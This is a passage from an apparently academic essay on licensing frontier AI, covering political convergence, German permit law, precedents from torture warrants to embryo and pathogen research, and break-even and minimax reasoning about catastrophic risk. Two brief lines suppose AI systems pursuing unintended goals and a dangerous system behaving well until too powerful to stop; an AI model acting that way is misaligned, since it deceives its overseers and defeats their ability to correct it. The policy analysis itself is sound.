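A rule that developers must protect their models' weights from theft could win this kind of agreement. A prohibitionist wants as few people as possible to have the model, a conditional supporter wants to keep it away from criminals, and a permissive supporter wants to protect the company's property. But Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who must decide many cases quickly, and he accepted that abstract principles have a larger role in democratic politics. His idea suits an official handling applications better than a legislature deciding whether the industry should exist.

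Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, arguing that people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, could work with people worried about catastrophes from future systems. Both groups might want researchers to take more care over publishing work that others could misuse, the first to protect vulnerable people now and the second to prepare for more powerful AI. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and action is urgent.

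Stix and Maas also warned that an agreement may break down suddenly because nobody has worked out where it ends, and that settling early may cut short a conversation that would have led to a better policy. They warned too that people may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", without specifying what a developer should do. Licensing is a harder case than theirs. The two groups they considered both wanted to make AI development more responsible, whereas the camps in the licensing debate disagree about whether frontier development should happen at all.

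Prohibition and licensing can still be combined. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's plan for Britain, would forbid any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. It would also create three licences: one for training models with more than 10²⁵ operations, one for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, and one for applications built on licensed models. A data centre at that limit would need over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the second licence would cover facilities much too small to train a frontier model quickly. Under a version of the plan for other countries, the regulator could also withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue offenders under criminal law.

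ControlAI sees licensing as a way to help enforce a prohibition. A company might accept the same licence because it wants legal certainty for building more capable models. Both could support the law while expecting opposite results.

Even shared reasons may not justify a rule to everyone. Holder (2004), in *Rethinking Political Justification*, argued that a person's moral beliefs are often interconnected, and that isolating one for use in a public argument can change whether the person finds the argument convincing. A prohibitionist may agree that stolen weights are dangerous and that licensing would reduce theft, but hold both beliefs as part of a larger view that the weights should not exist. A politician could then defend the licence using only premises the prohibitionist accepts and still fail to justify it to them.

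### A vote among the three camps

Suppose a committee has one member from each camp, and they rank the options as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitionist | Ban | Licence | Open development |
| Conditional supporter | Licence | Ban | Open development |
| Permissive supporter | Open development | Licence | Ban |

If the members vote only for their first choices, they tie. But nobody ranks the licence last, so it beats either rival by two to one in a head-to-head vote. The conditional and permissive supporters choose it over a ban, and the prohibitionist and the conditional supporter choose it over open development.

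The licence is therefore a workable compromise, but the votes don't justify it. A member can rank an option second without finding it acceptable. A person who gives a robber their wallet prefers this to being shot, but the robbery is still wrong. The permissive supporter prefers a licence to a ban but has no reason to prefer it to open development, so the example does not satisfy the second premise of the convergence argument. The result also depends on who has a vote. If two more prohibitionists join the committee, the ban beats the licence by three to two, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

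The compromise can also fail if a licence makes a later ban less likely. Suppose the prohibitionist gives a ban 10 points, a licence 4 and open development 0, while the permissive supporter gives open development 10, a licence 4 and a ban 0. Suppose also that passing the licence would rule out a ban, whereas continuing with open development would leave a 50% chance that the public demanded and got one. Open development then gives each of them a 50% chance of 10 points, which is worth 5 points, more than the 4 for a licence. Both vote against the licence, and it loses by two to one.

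With these scores, the licence fails whenever the chance of a later ban is between 40% and 60%. Below 40%, the prohibitionist accepts the licence because a ban is too unlikely to wait for. Above 60%, the permissive supporter accepts it as protection against a ban. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that people who agree on the ranking of three options can still disagree about a bill, because the bill also affects which options will be available later. The convergence view therefore needs a political forecast.

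### Licensing as a way to find out

Unlike a compromise, a provisional licence is supposed to help settle the dispute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) offers some encouragement, arguing that researchers who disagree fundamentally about AI can still agree on better ways to measure it and on procedures for reducing uncertainty. For example, experts disagree about how dangerous it is to release models openly, but many agree that they should measure the marginal risk, which is the additional danger created by open release. A licensing law could make such measurements a condition of the licence.

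The measurements would help with the factual dispute more than with the dispute about values. Prohibitionists also have reason to object to learning by doing. A drug trial exposes volunteers, whereas an accident with a frontier model could harm people who never agreed to the risk. If a single training run might be disastrous, doing the run to find out is what prohibitionists want to prevent. The provisional argument is therefore stronger for small steps beyond models that people already understand than for a large leap.

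A provisional arrangement also needs a way to end. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For an agreement to limit AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify the conditions under which development could safely proceed. These conditions should be accurate, so that they track the real danger, and verifiable, so that everyone can tell whether developers have met them.

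These aims conflict. Anyone can check whether ten years have passed, but they would learn little about safety from the date. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, which is much closer to what people want to know. But a government might think the council too cautious or not cautious enough, or care more about unemployment than the council does. Companies would also have an incentive to satisfy the wording of any condition without serving its purpose. A licensing law has the same difficulty. It also needs to specify which results would stop development as well as which would allow it, because a state that would grant a licence whatever the results is not using the law to find anything out.

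### When a safety test is inconclusive

Suppose all three camps have accepted a law that lets a company train a larger model only if its current one is "adequately safe". Testers spend three weeks trying to get the current model to help them design a biological weapon. They fail, but they can't rule out that a more skilled team would succeed.

The prohibitionist says the official must refuse the licence because the company has not shown the model to be safe, while the permissive supporter says the official must grant it because the testers found no danger. The conditional supporter may want more tests, or permission for a smaller training run. Each interprets the law according to their own reason for accepting it, and until now their different reasons did not matter.

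Sunstein noted that legislators could often create regulatory agencies only by agreeing on vague requirements, such as "a margin of safety", and leaving others to specify them. In AI licensing, the licensing official has to specify them. Rawls went further and called an agreement on principles of justice "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess the evidence for applying them.

The evidence may not bring the camps together even if they all reason well. Suppose the test detects a dangerous ability 60% of the time when a model has one, and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, someone who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was dangerous should lower that estimate to about 4%, while someone who began at 50% should lower it only to about 29%. If the law set the acceptable chance at 5%, the first person would grant the licence and the second would refuse it.

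A legislature could decide in advance how officials must treat an inconclusive result. ControlAI would forbid companies to develop or deploy any system for which nobody can make a robust safety case, meaning a strong argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. Under that rule, an official would refuse a license if the result were inconclusive. A permissive legislature could instead require the official to prove danger before refusing. But to choose between these rules, the camps would have to settle the question they had left open in order to agree. They also could not borrow an accepted standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among the unsolved problems how to define acceptable risk in terms of actual harms and how to weigh competing aims when uncertainty is high.

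On the independence view, the official should ask whether refusing the license would reduce harm, which depends on whether a rival would train a similar model anyway. On the provisional view, the official can order more tests, but somebody still has to decide whether the company may start training while it waits for the results.

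## Does licensing an activity endorse it?

A company that receives a frontier AI licence will probably announce it, and many people will conclude that the government approves of the company's work. Restaurants put hygiene certificates in their windows to create a similar impression. This apparent approval gives opponents of frontier AI a reason to resist a licensing law even if each of its rules would reduce harm.

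A second objection is that licensing gives both companies and the regulator an interest in the activity continuing. A company that has built its business on a licence will fight to keep it. The regulator's inspectors have jobs only as long as there is something to inspect, and if licence fees pay their salaries, the regulator loses income each time it refuses a licence. These interests can matter even if nobody is corrupt, because an inspector who has worked for ten years to make AI development safer may sincerely believe that it is now safe enough.

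Other movements have faced the same problem. Sterri and Skjelbred ask in *Automation and Its Discontents* whether people who want to abolish animal farming should oppose welfare reforms, which help animals but risk "putting a friendly face on a practice that should be abolished". Socialists similarly argued over whether to support reforms that made capitalism more bearable.

The two objections don't always apply together, because a state can condemn an activity and still come to depend on it. Governments, for example, require health warnings on cigarette packets and also collect tobacco tax.

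### Two kinds of prohibition

A distinction in German administrative law helps with the first objection. Under a preventive prohibition subject to permit, the state regards an activity as acceptable and forbids it only so that officials can check conditions first. Anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to a permit. Under a repressive prohibition subject to exemption, the state regards the activity as unwelcome, and officials may allow exceptions at their discretion.

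Running a security-guard business belongs to the first kind. The statute does not expressly entitle applicants to a permit, but *Videofallbesprechung Anspruch auf Bewachererlaubnis*, a law school exercise from FernUniversität in Hagen, infers that right from the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation.

Arms exports show the contrast more clearly, because Germany treats two classes of military goods differently. Under section 6 of the *War Weapons Control Act*, nobody is entitled to a licence for war weapons. According to *A restrictive, responsible policy on the export of military equipment*, a guide from the German economics ministry (BMWK), applicants must also prove that what they want to do with the weapons is in the public interest. Other military equipment comes under a statute that starts from the freedom to trade abroad, so an exporter is in principle entitled to a licence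 unless security, foreign policy or another listed reason counts against it.

A frontier AI law could follow either model.

| | Preventive prohibition | Repressive prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature's starting point | Training frontier models is acceptable if done safely | Training frontier models is unwelcome |
| A developer that meets every safety condition | Is entitled to a licence | May still get a refusal |
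| Who has to make the case | The regulator, to justify refusing | The developer, to justify an exception |
| What a licence implies | The developer met the conditions | This project deserved an exception |

An entitlement is valuable because a court can enforce it. *Freedom of Exporting in Germany* (Hohmann, 2018) describes a 1996 case in which a Frankfurt court ordered the export agency to issue two licences for handgun parts bound for Venezuela. The agency had no evidence of a concrete danger, so the exporter had a right to the licences. An AI developer with the same kind of right could sue a regulator that refused it a licence out of general unease.

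But judges can weaken the right by deferring to officials. In 2015 another chamber of the same court considered a refusal to license the export of protective vests to a police unit in Kazakhstan. The exporter argued that the vests, which weighed about 20 kilograms and went under clothing, were of little use for suppressing demonstrations. The court gave the government broad discretion and checked only whether its facts were accurate and its reasoning plausible. Hohmann, a lawyer who acts for exporters, thought the court should have examined the facts more closely.

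A repressive prohibition answers the endorsement objection better, because the legislature would have written its disapproval into the law. But it would also give officials wide discretion, which Rawls's reasoning about institutions counts against. Companies would find it hard to plan a data centre, though prohibitionists might see that as an advantage.

To choose between the models, however, the legislature seems to need a view on whether frontier AI is acceptable, and its citizens disagree about that. The legal scholar Schreiber (2000), in *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz*, a study of environmental permits, criticised using social undesirability to separate two kinds of prohibition in a heterogeneous society. He proposed keeping both kinds but separating them by how much power the legislature gives officials to shape the outcome. Under that approach, a legislature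 could give an AI regulator discretion because the subject is complicated and changes quickly, without declaring the activity welcome or unwelcome.

Disapproval in a statute also doesn't guarantee that exceptions will be rare. The German ministry calls its policy on military exports "extremely restrictive", but in 2018 the government issued individual licences for military equipment worth €4.82 billion, across both classes of goods. EuroStemCell's *Regulation of stem cell research in Germany* describes another exception. Deriving stem cell lines from human embryos is a crime in Germany, but researchers may import lines that existed before a cut-off date. The date was meant to stop German demand from causing the destruction of more embryos. In 2008 parliament moved it from January 2002 to May 2007 because researchers wanted newer lines. A law that banned new frontier models but let companies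 keep using old ones would probably face similar requests.

### Torture warrants

Torture is a hard test for the idea that the state can license something without endorsing it. After the September 11 attacks, the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz proposed requiring American interrogators to get a judge's warrant before torturing a suspect who might know about an imminent attack. In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), he wrote that he was against torture but expected officials to use it in such an emergency whether or not it was legal. He preferred that they do it openly, with a judge's name on the order. He also thought the warrant requirement would reduce torture, because interrogators would have to convince someone outside their agency.

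This is an extreme form of the independence argument that rules that reduce and expose the practice are justified because it will continue anyway. Dershowitz's critics disputed both the prediction that it would continue and the inference that this would justify the rules.

Henry Shue had suggested another way to get accountability. In *Torture* (1978), he accepted that torture could be the lesser evil in some imaginable case, but he wanted it to remain illegal even then. An interrogator who believed it was necessary would have to break the law and then defend the decision at trial. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), Shue argued that the imaginary case was misleading because it left out the organisation behind the interrogator. Torturers need training and practice, so a state that wants skilled ones available for a rare emergency has to maintain an institution that produces them, and that institution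 will also be used when there is no emergency.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron worried more about how authorising torture would affect the rest of the law. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), he described the ban on torture as an archetype, a rule that stands for a much wider principle. Here the principle is that the law does not rule people through brutality. Lawyers who object to police beatings or forced confessions can point out how close these come to torture. Waldron thought such objections would lose much of their force if judges could authorise torture itself.

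There is some historical evidence for each side. The English Privy Council issued torture warrants between 1540 and 1640, and the legal historian John Langbein found records of 81. The practice then died out, so warrants did not make it permanent. Langbein still warned that once torture was lawful, some people could gain an interest in continuing it. In Israel, an official commission concluded in 1987 that interrogators could use "a moderate measure of physical pressure". By 1998 the human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the security service was torturing at least 850 Palestinians a year, and in 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that the service had no authority to use such methods. The Israeli system differed from Dershowitz's proposal because it relied on internal guidelines rather than judges, but it shows how an exception for emergencies can become routine.

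Much of this criticism depends on torture already being illegal. A warrant would have relaxed a prohibition that people had spent centuries establishing, and frontier AI has no comparable prohibition. Shue's point about institutions also has less force here, because AI companies built theirs without waiting for a licence. If a country had already banned frontier AI, or was about to, the comparison would be much closer, because a licence would relax that rule and opponents could reasonably say that the state was making the practice normal.

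### Embryo research in Britain

In 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee's 1984 report proposed that researchers should need a licence to use human embryos, and that it should be a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days.

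Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial support to a bill that would have stopped the research, but the bill ran out of time. Two medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists and patients campaigned for research into infertility and inherited disease. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to let research continue, and that year's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created a regulator to license it.

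Licensing probably helped save embryo research from a ban, since members of parliament could vote for something that already had rules. A prohibitionist could conclude from this history that licensing saved the research, but the campaign and the medical prospects also changed minds, and we can't separate their effects from that of licensing.

Catholic and anti-abortion groups continued to call for an end to the practice. The ProLife Alliance went to court to argue that the Act did not cover embryos made by cloning. It won in 2001 but lost on appeal.

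Meanwhile, Parliament expanded the kinds of research that could be licensed. It added research into serious disease in 2001, which allowed the regulator to license stem cell work, and in 2008 it permitted research on embryos that combine human and animal material. In 2016 the regulator licensed a London laboratory to edit the genes of human embryos. But the number of embryos patients donated to research fell from 17,925 in 2004 to 675 in 2019, according to the regulator's figures.

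The 14-day limit lasted much longer than many opponents had predicted, partly because for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos growing for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket opposition to longer experiments in 2021. In 2024 the British regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days, a change that only Parliament can make. The regulator had medical reasons, such as learning why miscarriages happen, but someone worried about entrenchment would also expect it to make this recommendation.

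### Animal experiments in Britain

The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires three licences for an experiment on a living vertebrate: one for the person who carries it out, one for the project and one for the establishment where it takes place. Before granting a project licence, the Home Office must weigh the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefits. It must refuse if researchers could get the result without animals.

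The British Veterinary Association and some animal welfare reformers helped to shape the Act, while the main anti-vivisection societies called it a "vivisectors' charter". The societies had good reason to think they could not win under its rules, because weighing harm against benefit assumes that enough benefit can make an experiment acceptable, and they denied this. They could argue that a particular project would be too painful or teach too little, but the test did not allow for their view that scientists may not use animals as tools at all.

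British laboratories carried out more than five million procedures on animals a year in the early 1970s, under an older law. The annual total fell from about 3.6 million in 1987, the first year of the new licensing system, to 2.6 million in 2001. It then rose to 4.1 million in 2015, largely because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice, and was back to 2.6 million in 2024. The licensing system was in force throughout the period since 1987, so it can't by itself explain these changes, and new scientific methods seem to have mattered more.

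Ministers have also used the system to end some experiments. In the late 1990s, the government stopped granting licences for tests of cosmetics and for experiments on great apes. It did not need to create a new inspectorate or find out who was doing the work. But these were easy cases, because cosmetics tests were a tiny share of the total and British laboratories had not used great apes for years. In November 2025, the government went further and published a strategy with dates for replacing some common animal tests, as alternatives were becoming available.

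### Dangerous pathogens in the United States

American rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous have changed more abruptly. In 2011, two research groups announced that they had altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets. Some scientists thought such work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while others thought it could start one. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10.

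The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework under which experts from across the health department would review a proposal before the government funded it. They would ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Strictly speaking, the review was a condition of funding rather than a licence, and it did not cover privately funded research.

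Critics did not accept that it settled the matter. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had campaigned for the pause, objected in 2019 that the department had approved experiments without publishing its reasoning. Others complained that officials sent only a few projects for the full review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government wrote stricter rules, and that summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects.

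Unlike British animal experiments, these experiments have no public count, so it is hard to say whether the research grew between the two pauses. But review did not make the research permanent. The government could stop it quickly because it was funding the work and had records of who was doing what. It has much less financial control over frontier AI companies, which raise their own money. A licensing regime would give it similar records and a legal power to stop training, but the companies would have more to lose than a university laboratory and more money to spend on resisting an order to stop.

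### Would a licence make a ban easier?

The fields in all three precedents moved more slowly than AI. Britain took six years to turn Warnock's report into a statute, and her limit still made sense when it became law. A rule about frontier models could be obsolete after a delay that long. The worst outcomes were also less severe. People who object to embryo research or animal experiments object mainly to what happens in the laboratory, so a mistaken licence does not endanger the public. Pathogen research is the closest comparison because it could start a pandemic, but even a very bad pandemic would probably leave survivors who could change the rules. If frontier AI could cause human extinction, a state might not be able to learn from a mistaken licence.

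Philosophers who want a ban have raised another problem with licensing, which is that it might prevent accidents too well. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose argument Sterri and Skjelbred discuss, suggest that efforts to prevent AI accidents could increase the risk of extinction. They argue that people are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen serious harm, so a policy that prevents small accidents may also prevent the public alarm that would lead to a ban. They recommend focusing instead on using accidents, when they happen, to win support for one. By this reasoning, prohibitionists should worry most about licensing regimes that are effective at preventing accidents.

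Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the chance of serious accidents for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. Allowing accidents in order to build support for a ban might also fail. Companies could describe a small accident as a fault they can fix, a very large one could come too late, and a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Campaigners would lose credibility if they had done nothing to prevent the accident they cited as evidence.

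In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who enforces safety rules loosely in the hope that an accident will rally support for a ban. The regulator intends the harm to benefit other people, and so seems to use the victims as a mere means. A regulator who kept the rules loose to encourage economic growth might not wrong the victims in this way, but would have no reason to expect an accident of the right size.

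Sterri and Skjelbred propose relying on job losses instead. They argue that if AI replaced workers quickly, labour movements in many countries might demand a ban on frontier research, and that a lost job is harder to dismiss as a technical fault. They accept that this strategy is "ethically dubious" too, since it may involve speeding up automation and opposing measures that would soften its effects. Mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power or make countries less willing to cooperate. Their argument at least shows that a ban need not depend on accidents, since a licensing regime that prevented disasters would do little to hide unemployment.

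A regulator could also approve every step towards a catastrophe while following its rules correctly. Vredenburgh makes this point about the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Each new AI system may add so little risk that the principle does not forbid it, even when all the systems together add far too much. Licensing officials normally consider one application at a time, so they are especially likely to miss the combined risk. If each new model carried an independent 0.2% chance of catastrophe and the law allowed up to 1% per model, officials would approve every one. After 50 models, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%.

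A legislature could deal with this by limiting the total risk, as governments limit a fishery's annual catch before dividing it among boats. The regulator would then have to estimate the combined risk from all the models it had approved and stop issuing licences when the estimate reached the limit. Such estimates would be very uncertain, but without them nobody would be responsible for asking when the country had accepted enough risk. Vredenburgh also recommends testing whole systems for fragility, as central banks have done with stress tests since the financial crisis. A regulator with access to every large developer could do this better than one that only read published reports.

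The effect of a licence on a later ban depends on what it would add to what already exists. Frontier AI companies already have investors, staff and political influence, though legal certainty would probably strengthen them. Most states still lack the inspectors and records they would need to enforce a ban, so in that respect a licence would help prohibitionists more than it would help the companies. It could still hurt prohibitionists by making the public feel that somebody had dealt with the problem, as may have happened with embryo research between 1985 and 1990.

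Some features of the law would reduce this risk. Taxes rather than licence fees could pay for the inspectors. The law could state that no one is entitled to a licence, and each licence could expire after one model or a short period. Schreiber found that the German constitution allows permits to be time-limited and regularly updated, although industry wants lasting permits so that it can plan its investments. AI companies would want the same, and a legislature that agreed would make a later ban more expensive.

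## Does deep uncertainty strengthen or weaken the case for a licence?

Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. If officials did, they could judge a licence much as they judge a flood barrier, by comparing the damage it should prevent with its cost. Some people think this uncertainty is a reason for caution, and others think it leaves the state without good grounds for restricting development. We start with a calculation that assumes the odds are known, to see what difference the uncertainty makes.

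### The break-even point

Suppose a regulator reviews each new frontier model before its developer may proceed. On average, the licence does more good than harm if

p × s × L > D + (1 − p) × f × B

The left-hand side is the expected harm the licence prevents. p is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe without a review, s is the share of such catastrophes a review would stop, and L is the loss from a catastrophe. The right-hand side is the expected loss from the licence itself. D is the loss from the delay, f is the chance that the regulator wrongly blocks a safe model, and B is the benefit people lose if it does.

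For illustration, let L be 10,000 units, s 0.5, D 10, f 0.1 and B 100. The two sides are then equal when p is about 0.4%, so the licence is worthwhile if more than about one in 250 unreviewed models would cause a catastrophe. Changing one assumption at a time moves this break-even point substantially.

| Assumption | Break-even value of p |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.4% |
| Review stops 5% of catastrophes, not 50% | 3.9% |
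| A catastrophe costs 1,000, not 10,000 | 3.9% |
| Delay costs 100, not 10 | 2.2% |
| Blocking a safe model loses 10,000, not 100 | 16.8% |

The second and third rows match because s and L appear only as a product, so a regulator that rarely notices danger is as poor an investment as one that guards against a much smaller disaster. Foreign rivals also affect s. If half of the training that the licence should have stopped moved to a country without one, s would fall to 0.25 and the break-even point would double to 0.8%. If the licence held back careful developers while a careless rival took the lead, s could be negative, and no value of p would justify the licence.

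### A range instead of a number

Now suppose p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and nobody can say which values are more likely. One way to decide is minimax regret. For each option, we work out how much worse, at most, it could turn out to be than the alternative, then choose the option with the smallest figure.

If p is 0.1%, the licence prevents 5 units of expected harm and costs about 20, so the regret from licensing is 15 units. If p is 10%, the licence prevents 500 units and costs 19, so the regret from not licensing is 481 units. Minimax regret therefore favours the licence by a wide margin.

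The margin depends on L. With a loss of 1,000 instead of 10,000, the largest regrets would be about 19 from licensing and 31 from not licensing, and below a loss of about 770 the rule would favour not licensing. The ends of the range for p matter just as much. Someone who thought that p could not be above 0.6% would get the opposite answer even with L at 10,000, because minimax regret depends only on the two extremes. If blocking a safe model could lose 10,000 units, licensing would be a mistake at every value of p in the range. Wide uncertainty strengthens the case for a licence only when the worst possible loss without one is much larger than any loss the licence could cause.

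### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It would be a terrible rule for daily life, because it would forbid crossing a road to buy lunch if there were any chance of being killed. Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only in special conditions. In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Stephen Gardiner (2006) used the same conditions to work out when the precautionary principle is sensible. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, care fairly little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody could stop an activity just by imagining a disaster.

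In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson argued that AI is a prime candidate for maximin. Governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without knowing the exact odds. Tokson cited a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equally bad. Tokson thought it unreasonable to wait for a more precise figure.

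AI meets some of Gardiner's conditions more clearly than others. Nobody has reliable odds for a permanent loss of human control. Almost everyone would find human extinction unacceptable, but people disagree about whether it is a realistic outcome. The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the potential gains. That may be true of a healthy person with a comfortable income, but someone with motor neurone disease might care about those gains more than anything else.

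Strict maximin also leads to the surprising conclusion that the licence in the example should be rejected. The review misses half of all catastrophes, so the worst outcome with a licence is a catastrophe plus the loss from the delay, or 10,010 units, compared with 10,000 without a licence. Maximin would justify only a policy that ruled the catastrophe out altogether. Prohibitionists may welcome this, but it would not justify a ban that some country could evade.

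Tokson's version is looser, since it favours regulation that reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk even if some risk remains. That is more sensible, but the claim that a licence reduces a risk is already a claim about probabilities. One compromise is to compare the expected losses at the most dangerous value of p. If that value is 10%, the expected loss is 1,000 units without the licence and 519 with it, so the licence is better. Someone still has to decide how high p could be.

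### Can anyone estimate the odds?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of extinction by AI. Car insurers can estimate risk from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to be used this way. Scientists can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates differ enormously.

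The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median person trained in forecasting put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. These forecasts cover all AI until 2100, whereas p covers one model, but disagreement this wide could easily put two people on opposite sides of a break-even point.

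Forecasters' track records don't show whose estimates of AI risk are right. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. They calculated that, with a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks.

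Tokson replied that experts can estimate the parts of the problem separately, then multiply those probabilities to get a probability for the whole. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, which is some evidence about whether AI will become more capable than people in general. Evidence on the other parts includes that existing systems sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

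Estimating the probability in parts is better than guessing it outright, but it does not narrow the range much. If each of three parts could have a probability anywhere from 10% to 50%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected in a comment below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. This is a good objection, because somebody too uncertain to say that p is above 0.4% is also too uncertain to say that it is below.

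Ignorance about p does not favour either licensing or doing nothing unless we add a rule such as minimax regret, or a view about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a claim about political legitimacy rather than forecasting. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The licence in the example fails that test, because if p were zero it would cost 20 units and prevent nothing. But a policy should also do well if the risk is high, and doing nothing fails that test.

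### Listing what could go wrong

Deep uncertainty also means that some possible harms are unknown, yet p has to cover those too. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicines. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does. With frontier AI, the regulator often has no such well-defined harm to assign a probability to.

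Carpenter and colleagues propose borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate what they would pay if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing in a stated direction. For AI, one team would regularly write scenarios in similar detail, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate each one's likelihood and the damage it would do. If the underwriters expected a particular attack on hospital computers about once in 200 years, with losses of $10 billion, that attack would add $50 million to the expected annual loss. As the first team wrote more scenarios, fewer of the possible harms would remain unimagined.

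They think the method should restrain excessive fear as well as complacency, because an implausible disaster looks less likely once somebody has to explain how it would happen. The underwriters would still be guessing about events without precedent, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint would partly apply to them too. But outsiders can argue more usefully about a specific scenario, such as an attack on hospital computers, than about a single probability of human extinction. A regulator could also use the scenarios to decide what to look for in its reviews, even if it distrusted the probabilities.

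### What delay costs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including precaution, because each carries risks. A cautious drug agency protects patients from bad medicines, but some patients die while they wait for good ones. Sunstein still accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose odds nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the harms and expense of precaution.

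Winter and Bullock (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Radical Optionality*. They point out that AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. They also doubt that the risks of advanced AI are any more "infinite" than its benefits, which might include preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk to humanity only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks. Otherwise, delay leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that superintelligence could have reduced.

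The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is well known for warning about superintelligence, has also made the most detailed case that waiting for it does serious harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately had a chance x of killing everyone, it would still increase life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 was more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. The threshold is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year assumption, and it would fall to 33% if AI medicine added only 20 years.

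That calculation compares launching now with never launching. A licence would more often delay a launch than prevent it, and during the delay safety research could lower the risk while people went on dying of other causes. If research cut the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's simplest formula would give no delay for an initial risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and a little over nine years for 50%.

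These results are very sensitive to the death rate. The formula uses a rate of 2.5% a year, or about 200 million people, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. Bostrom's daily figure implies about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Using 0.75% lengthens the delay for an initial risk of 20% from eight months to about 11 years. The true rate would rise slowly, though, as the people now alive grew older.

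Bostrom also considers more realistic models, in which researchers make their fastest progress on safety once they have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If tests can reveal danger, the developer should use the results to decide when to launch, rather than choose a date beforehand. This is close to what a deployment licence would require. He says that a rule permitting only systems that meet safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that it would be hard to write the standards precisely enough. A badly designed pause might also come too early, push development into military programmes or turn into a permanent ban.

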